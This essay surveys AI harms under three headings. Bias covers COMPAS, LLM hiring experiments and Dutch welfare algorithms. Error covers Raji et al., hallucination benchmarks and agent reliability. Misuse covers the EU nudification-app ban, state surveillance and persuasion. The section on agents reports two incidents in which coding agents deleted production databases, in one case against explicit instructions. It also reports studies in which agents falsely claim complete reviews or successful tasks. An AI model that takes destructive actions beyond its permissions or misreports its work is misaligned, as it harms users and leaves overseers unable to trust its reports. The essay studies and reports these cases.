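A harder problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the recorded difference in reoffending comes from policing. Neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's can detect this, because both use arrest records to measure reoffending.

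### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that no realistic score could provide together. The proof uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- the base rate, p: the share of the group who reoffend
- the positive predictive value, PPV: the share of the people flagged as high risk who reoffend
- the true positive rate, TPR: the share of reoffenders whom the score flags
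- the false positive rate, FPR: the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags

They are related by this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 400 of them. Since 80% of its flags are right, it flags 500 people in total, 100 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%.

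In the second group the base rate is 20%, so 200 people reoffend. The score catches 160 of them and flags 200 people in total, 40 of them wrongly. Those 40 are out of 800 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is only 5%. A non-reoffender is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the score catches the same share of reoffenders.

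Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 5% means giving up equality on another measure. If 80% of flags are still to be correct, the score can catch only 20% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 80% in the other group. If it is still to catch 80% of them, 94% of its flags in the first group must be correct, so a flag no longer means the same thing for both groups. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong.

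In Chouldechova's data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some gap in error rates was unavoidable, but it didn't have to be as large as it was. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. Calculated from ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of about 1.6. COMPAS also flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, which contributes another factor of 1.4. Its flags were slightly more reliable for black defendants, which lowers the ratio a little. The county could have changed these figures by setting a different cut-off for each race, but then two people with the same score could have received different ratings because of their race.

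Chouldechova argues that which inequality is worse depends on what happens to the people with high scores. The equation doesn't include this. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that one group's non-reoffenders suffer more. Some courts instead use scores to decide who gets extra help, and a false positive there may benefit the person who receives it.

### Hiring experiments on language models

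Much of the recent evidence concerns language models that screen job applications. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all Fortune 500 companies use, must face claims of discrimination against black, female and older applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models with the identical-application method. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

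GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with black names. This gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. In a similar comparison of men and women, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

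Gao and colleagues suspect that developers caused the reversal by adjusting their models' behaviour after the initial training. This is plausible, but the experiment included only one model from 2023, so the evidence about earlier models is weak. The models also had to answer in one word, without first reasoning in writing, and recruiters may use commercial products built on them quite differently. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a language model will copy employers' old prejudices, and a company that corrected for them without checking whether the model had them might make the discrimination worse.

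The gap between groups also doesn't show how often a name changed the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It sometimes favored the candidate with the black name and sometimes the one with the white name, and most of these differences cancelled out to leave the 3-point gap. If they had cancelled out exactly, the model would have counted as unbiased even though it was still turning people down because of their names.

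### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness tests mostly examine the wrong thing. Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who became disillusioned while helping to write a textbook on fairness in machine learning. In Narayanan's view, fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation, its rules, the staff who apply them and the people they decide about. An error rate describes only one component of that system and is at best loosely connected to what happens to people.

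When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than black defendants statewide, but within any one county the two groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the score alone would not have predicted.

Narayanan also asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. The county would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, based on a score they could hardly understand or challenge. Narayanan argues that this practice needs a debate, which the comparison between races has displaced, but does not claim that the practice is always wrong.

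Another part of the objection is political. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. A white resident's chance of living in a neighbourhood with the service was more than double a black resident's. Someone could define fairness to justify almost any answer about how far Amazon should make up for a history of segregation. Narayanan thinks the public has to decide how far Amazon should go, and that experts who present their answer as a technical matter will meet resistance.

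The claim about outcomes seems too strong for some systems. If a company automatically rejects every applicant a model classifies as unsuitable, the model's decisions are the outcomes. Narayanan's claim is more convincing where a judge or caseworker decides how to act on the score, or where most of the harm comes from what the organisation does after the scoring.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

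Narayanan gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of damage done by the organisation. According to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, the Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019, and treated dual nationality and foreign origin as signs of risk. Many families lost their homes or jobs. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

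The number of victims is still in dispute. Some 69,000 people applied for compensation, and by March 2026 the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). In June the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation had not been victims, according to a summary of its investigation in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

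A bias audit could have caught the use of nationality. It would have helped much less with what the tax office did next. In a case that a court in The Hague decided in November 2026, the office had reclaimed, offset or withheld about €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits and later from her wages, and she said she lost her home twice. These details come from *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, a report by the partisan website De Dagelijkse Standaard. The court considered the family's case exceptional.

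Narayanan blames scandals like this one on missing procedural protections, because officials accused people based on flawed data and gave them no proper chance to appeal. If the tax office had ignored nationality and made the same number of false accusations at random, more of the victims would have been families with only Dutch nationality, but the accusations would have been just as hard to fight.

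### The case for testing anyway

The best argument for fairness testing is that, without it, people may not find out about discrimination. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model discriminated against vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

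Amsterdam did test. It built a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, using 15 pieces of information that did not explicitly include gender or ethnic background. The first version produced these results:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
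| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, where Dutch applicants did worse. The city had to choose which measure to equalise, and picked the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. After it gave some training examples more weight than others, most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

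From June to August 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but these didn't find problems at a noticeably higher rate. The city shelved it that November.

Narayanan could reasonably point out that the model had looked much fairer before real people depended on it. But the city found the original bias and its reversal only because it kept measuring, and then it stopped. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, which is a reason to keep testing once a system is in use.

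Narayanan accepts part of this defence. Statistical measures can be useful warning signs, and public scrutiny has led to some corrections. Amazon, for example, abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police changed a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs Narayanan's essay with one by Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks no system can be completely fair but fairness is still an important aim.

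Software is also easier to test than people. Nobody could show one recruiter 24,024 pairs of applications and expect honest, consistent answers. Xiang (2024) compares AI to a mirror because it reflects just and unjust patterns in the society that produced it. A test that finds bias in a hiring model may therefore give an employer good reason to examine its past hiring too. If the test finds little or no bias, that is only weak evidence that the employer treats people fairly.

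### What a bias audit cannot object to

An audit that compares groups does not detect a problem when a tool does equally badly for every group, so a tool that scored everyone at random would pass. Broward County could have answered ProPublica by raising the false positive rate for white defendants to match the rate for black defendants. About 320 more white defendants would have wrongly received a higher-risk rating, and no black defendant would have been better off.

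Audits also tend to cover one system at a time. Narayanan notes that employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly to hire for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who create them. If these methods are demeaning, they demean mainly people on low incomes. Comparing the applicants for one job cannot show this, because all of them went through the same process. It would also miss the fact that many employers had used the same tool to reject the same applicant.

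The hardest cases for the category of bias are systems that treat people equally but serve an unjust purpose. Suppose a government uses face recognition to identify people at protests, and the program often fails on dark skin. The usual remedy is to train the program on more photographs of dark-skinned people, which would let the government identify all protesters equally well. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) proposes replacing fairness as the goal with repair and redress for people harmed by algorithms.

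Pretrial detention may be a real example. Narayanan cites a survey in which the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. People regarded even a short time in jail as a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk tool can identify such people. Survey answers are a rough guide to the value of liberty, and a court might put more weight on public safety. But if Stevenson and Mayson are right, equal error rates would not have justified detaining anyone in Broward County, black or white, based on a COMPAS score.

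## Error: what the category captures and where it stops

A tool that works equally badly for everyone can pass a bias audit and still ruin people. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses cases like this to argue that people should ask whether an AI product works before most other questions. If it doesn't work, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm.

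### Four ways for a product to fail

Raji and colleagues started from a list of more than 800 AI controversies that journalists had compiled. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and sorted the failures into four groups.

Some products attempt an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's appearance "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between someone's looks and crime is prejudice about who counts as a criminal, so no improved version could work. Raji and colleagues also put many predictive policing tools in this group, because accurate records of where and when crimes happen do not exist. That classification is more debatable, since a tool might still be useful with imperfect records. Raji and colleagues accept that arguments that a task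 is impossible can rest on contested grounds and may need supporting evidence of actual failures.

Other tasks are feasible, but developers do them badly. In 2011 Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid support for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and some of them suddenly lost much of their support. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. The developers had thrown away two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest.

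A product can also fail after its release, in conditions its developers did not plan for. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, the search engine returned a list of things not to do, because its language model could not distinguish these from things to do. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches, which made false matches more likely.

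The last group is false claims about what a product can do. The startup ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

American law already deals with many of these failures. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive, and buyers can sue if goods are unfit for their ordinary purpose. Raji and colleagues see this as a practical advantage over complaints about discrimination, which often raise difficult legal questions. They may be too optimistic about product liability, since by their own account it had never led to a verdict over defective software.

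### The functionality assumption

Critics of AI often debate the ethics of a system while assuming that it works. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption. For example, audits of hiring software usually check whether each group's selection rate reaches 80% of the highest group's rate, but rarely test whether the software can identify good employees. The experiments with black and white names on job applications also cannot show whether a model would choose well among real candidates.

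The assumption can also lead critics to repeat a company's advertising. Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming that it could influence voters by working out their personalities, but its product was "barely better than chance" at assigning the right personality scores. Raji and colleagues borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power.

They supported their complaint with an earlier survey of AI ethics guidelines, few of which acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. But they named exceptions, including American rules for medical software and the European Union's draft AI Act.

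Outside the guidelines, error gets plenty of attention. Rao and colleagues found that system failures made up 37% of the risks that developers mentioned in July 2024, compared with 24% of the cases in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. Those developers were a small minority, though, since only 9,668 of 461,181 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) on the website Hugging Face contained real information about risk. Ordinary users also worry about error. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in Anthropic's 2026 study of more than 80,000 people, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

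So error has been neglected mainly in debates about principles and policy, at least up to 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that critics generally pay too much attention to error.

### How often language models make things up

A language model "hallucinates" when it presents something false or invented as fact. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026). Readers can learn little from these rates unless they know what the test counted as a hallucination.

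On AA-Omniscience, a well-known test, a model's hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 53 right and 41 wrong, and declined to answer the other 6. Someone who saw only the 88% figure might think the model answered nearly nine in ten questions wrong.

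Newer models do not always have lower hallucination rates on this test. In early 2026, Grok 4.20 set a record with a rate of 22%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in mid-2026, scored 7 points higher overall than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the rise to the model answering more often when it was uncertain.

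Web search reduces some kinds of error more than others. HalluHard, a test built by Swiss and German researchers, consists of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer among the models of late 2025, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, web search cut the rate of invented references from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of claims unsupported by the cited source fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. A reader who only checks that the references exist would miss most of the remaining errors.

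Lawyers have had particular trouble with invented references. A 2024 study of questions about American federal cases found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

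This doesn't show that the models got worse, because more lawyers were using AI and judges had presumably become more alert to it. But Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes only cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses anything that nobody noticed.

At least one kind of invention has hardly become rarer. Programmers often download packages of ready-made code by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can then publish harmful code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found in May 2026 that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best model in the original 2024 study invented 3.59%.

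Hallucinations are still generally becoming less common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged in February that they had become less likely since January 2025, although systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks. Newer models have since replaced all those mentioned here, so current rates may be quite different.

### Agents that delete data or report work they have not done

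On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

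The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials, which it tried to fix using an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but in practice gave it broad powers. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* therefore blames the infrastructure as well as the agent. In 2025, before the PocketOS deletion, an assistant made by Replit deleted another company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

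Such stories cannot show how often agents fail, but there are now good measurements of a less dramatic problem, in which an agent does part of a job and reports that it has finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. The files contained planted defects, and every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. The results, published in September 2026, were as follows.

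| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by failing to mention the gap. The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, partly because agents admitted gaps more often when reviewing a set of mathematical proofs whose defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the review was incomplete.

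These rates probably don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The rate in real work sessions is lower but still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and agents, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

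In one example, an agent told a developer that it had repaired a database and the missing tables would now exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. In cases like this, where the user objected and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. The harm from false reports that nobody challenges is unknown, and it may grow as people stop checking what agents do.

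Two other studies report higher figures, but for narrower questions. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found in June that false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures on a test of everyday app tasks, among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished. This figure does not measure how often agents fail. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), published in September, researchers deliberately disrupted web tasks. For four of the six text-based agents, between 54% and 85% of the runs they declared finished had failed. One agent submitted a shop return, received a fake confirmation and stopped without checking the order.

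Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. A grader who reads only the final report may prefer a confident claim of success to an honest account of unfinished work. The researchers did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3. OpenAI said it had reduced the problem by rewarding honest admissions of failure, but its later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If the explanation is right, these agents have learned to pursue a goal their developers did not intend, which is closer to misalignment than to an ordinary malfunction.

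### When better systems answer the objection

A critic who objects to a system only because it doesn't work has no objection once it does. Some of Raji and colleagues' arguments have weakened in this way as AI has improved. In 2022 they called the misuse of language models for disinformation a credible threat, but complained that people who worried about it ignored how limited the models were. They also called fears that humans would lose control of AI "extremely premature", arguing that a system has to work before it can work too well.

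By February 2026 the argument about misuse was largely out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content had influenced people as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that the use of AI for fraud and blackmail was well documented. They also found that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which weakens the same objection to worries about control. These findings don't affect Raji and colleagues' main point about products like MIDAS, which harmed people because they did not work.

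Other objections still apply when accuracy rises. Rabanser and colleagues tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, and also tested the models with reworded instructions and with faults such as failed connections. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the assistant tasks.

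Part of their reliability score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. The agent scores (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of its attempts that succeed, and the researchers average this over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its user knows what to expect. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

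They used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each. Inconsistency is also a kind of malfunction, so developers might eventually fix that too. But greater ability clearly doesn't resolve every complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz had seen was negative.

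Some objections would remain even if a system made no mistakes. When people in Idaho appealed against cuts to their support, the officials reviewing the appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results. Better data would have made the formula more accurate, but the formula would still have been secret, and the people who depended on it would have had no real way to challenge it.

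### Whose purpose the system failed

To call something an error, people have to agree on what the system was supposed to do. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system works "as intended by the developer or user". The developer and the user may disagree, and the person the system makes a decision about is often neither.

Raji and colleagues considered several definitions of a working product and found problems with each. One is that the product is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. Another is that it does what the seller promised, but the seller may have promised too little to solve the problem. A third is that it meets the expectations of everyone involved, but then almost any ethical complaint becomes a complaint about malfunction. Raji and colleagues settled for listing types of failure instead.

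One of their cases shows how much this choice matters. In 2014 the BBC found that some international students in Britain were getting visas by having other people sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for more cheating. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the quality of the evidence. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS wrongly classed between about 340 and 10,200 tests as invalid.

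ETS may have wanted to restore confidence in its exam, while the Home Office wanted to remove people who had cheated. A system that flagged too many students could serve both purposes fairly well, but it failed honest students who lost their visas. Raji and colleagues count the case as a design failure because the system was not built to protect the innocent. That seems right, but it depends on a moral judgement about what the Home Office owed those students, which measuring accuracy could not settle.

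Tests of hallucination involve a similar choice. AA-Omniscience's overall score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and neither adds nor deducts points for declining to answer. A lawyer, for whom a false citation is much worse than no citation, might want a heavier penalty for wrong answers and prefer a more cautious model.

An automated welfare system in Indiana increased application denials by 54%, and the governor kept it running. A family that wrongly lost its benefits would call the loss an error, but an official who wanted to spend less on welfare might think the system was working as intended. That official might also find it easier to apologise for a computer fault than to defend the cuts.

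## Misuse: what the category captures and where it stops

An official who kept a faulty welfare system because its mistakes saved money would not be making an error, but whether this counts as misuse depends on what the official meant to achieve. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This definition requires a person who acts, an intention and a harm, so it excludes accidents and incompetence. In practice, people must also be able to name the harm in advance, because nobody can intend a result they have not imagined, and no developer can build a filter against one.

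### Intention and harm

The company that runs a model usually cannot tell what its users intend. A question about how to break into a computer network may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to protect it. A message meant to steal a password can read much like ordinary marketing.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Anderljung and Hazell call misuse an "undeniably contentious and political" concept and try to keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn, but one of their examples is debatable. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to send Idaho 1,001 comments on its Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student explained where they came from. The student deliberately deceived a public body, but the public may have benefited, because the episode was part of the reason the federal government's website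 for public comments later added checks against automated submissions.

Measures against misuse nearly always get in the way of some good uses too. Anderljung and Hazell therefore compare the harm that a restriction prevents with the benefit that it destroys. If the restriction completely blocks whatever it catches, their formula comes to this:

harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (misuses × average harm × share of misuses blocked) ÷ (good uses × average benefit × share of good uses blocked)

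Suppose an image generator receives 1,000 ordinary requests for every abusive one, and an ordinary picture does one unit of good while an abusive one does 100 units of harm. A filter that blocks 90% of abusive requests and 3% of ordinary ones prevents 90 units of harm and loses 30 units of benefit, so it is worth having. If it instead blocks 15% of ordinary requests, it loses 150 units of benefit, which is more than the harm it prevents.

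The formula is harder to apply to real cases, because there is no common unit for measuring the harm of a humiliating picture against the benefit of a pleasant one. It also adds the harm and the lost benefit together, even though they rarely fall on the same people.

### How much misuse there is

The evidence that misuse happens is much better than the evidence of how common it is. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on the frequency or severity of AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images. The Reddit posts about scams and deepfakes show that ordinary people encounter both, but not how many people are victims.

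The most quoted figures on sexual images are percentages. According to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, the European Parliament has said that up to 95% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography, and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. These percentages show who is harmed, but not how many images exist.

Evidence on the use of AI in cyberattacks comes largely from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cite the companies' security analyses, which indicate that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools to help with their operations. A company can see only what happens on its own service, and it decides what to publish.

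It is harder to show that AI-generated disinformation works. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews a series of experiments in which AI changed people's minds, but finds no evidence of this happening outside experiments. Propagandists may be using AI without much success, or succeeding without anyone noticing.

Weapons are the most severe case and the one with the least evidence of actual harm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Some taxonomies treat these capabilities as a separate category of risk. In 2021 two researchers used drug-discovery software to produce a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours, and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Turning such a list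 into a weapon would still take much more work, and Anderljung and Hazell think controls on materials and manufacturing probably matter more than controls on the software.

### Nudification apps

A nudification app takes a photograph of a clothed person and produces a fake nude. Someone who uses one on a picture of a colleague is misusing AI by Anderljung and Hazell's definition, but is using the app as its maker intended. Critics who blame only the user overlook the maker's decision to build the app and offer it to the public. It isn't useful to call the harm an error either, since a more accurate app would do more harm.

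Anderljung and Hazell discuss an early example, DeepNude, and conclude that it would be better if some capabilities did not exist. Under their formula, such an app has so few good uses that banning it completely would sacrifice almost nothing of value.

The European Union reached a similar conclusion and amended the AI Act to ban these apps from 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led the work on the amendment, said victims had previously been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the ban would stop the harm "at source".

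The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) divides responsibility between "providers", who put a system on the market, and "deployers", who use it. It works roughly like this:

| Situation | Does the provider break the ban? | Does the deployer break the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent | Yes | Yes, if they use it for that |
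| A general image tool can foreseeably make such images and lacks adequate safeguards | Yes | Only if they set out to make such images |
| A general tool has adequate safeguards and someone gets around them | No, if the provider takes reasonable steps to correct the problem | Yes |
| A general tool produces such an image by accident | Only if it lacks adequate safeguards and the result was foreseeable | No |

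The provider of a general tool is therefore responsible for some misuse it never wanted. The test is whether such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that people can get without significant technical changes to the system. If so, the provider needs state-of-the-art safeguards that can be shown to make the images less likely. These could include removing certain pictures from the training data, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse.

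The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had worried that a ban might go too far, especially for open-source developers, who give their models away and cannot supervise how others use them. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when third parties misuse their systems. The final law is close to that position. Under it, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system.

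There are gaps on the user's side too. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so making a fake nude of a classmate will probably be a matter for criminal law.

The ban also covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. It followed international anger over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, these included fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The ban probably wouldn't cover such a picture, because the law exempts partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts.

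A provider that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators meant to act against them. On the same day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. So it is too early to know whether the ban will reduce the number of images.

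### When the user is the state

Anderljung and Hazell count China's use of face recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghurs as misuse, and cite a United Nations report that the persecution might constitute crimes against humanity. The Chinese government presumably sees the same systems as legitimate policing. The usual defences against misuse, such as checking customers' identities, closing accounts and reporting crimes, do not help when the police themselves are the customer. Other governments can restrict exports instead. In October 2022 the United States limited sales of AI chips to China, partly to prevent what it considered misuse of AI for domestic surveillance.

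Democracies have milder versions of the same problem. In February 2025 the EU banned live face recognition in public spaces, with exceptions that let the police use it against serious crimes such as terrorism. Two Belgian rights groups call the conditions for these exceptions "very vague" and want a complete ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU ban on ‘unacceptable’ AI comes into force with crucial details unresolved* (2025). They fear the police could use the technology for a wide range of offences and to track marginalised groups.

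Some of that would be misuse if officers broke the rules, but the groups mainly object to what the rules allow. A supporter of the exceptions could reply that finding a terrorist in a crowd justifies some intrusion on everyone else. Both sides might agree on what the police intend to do and still disagree about whether it should be allowed, so the definition of misuse cannot settle the argument.

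### The persuasion experiments

Political persuasion is an even harder case for the category, because democracy depends on people trying to change each other's minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Manipulation by AI is plausibly misuse, but it is less obvious what would be wrong with a chatbot that argued openly and very effectively for a tax cut.

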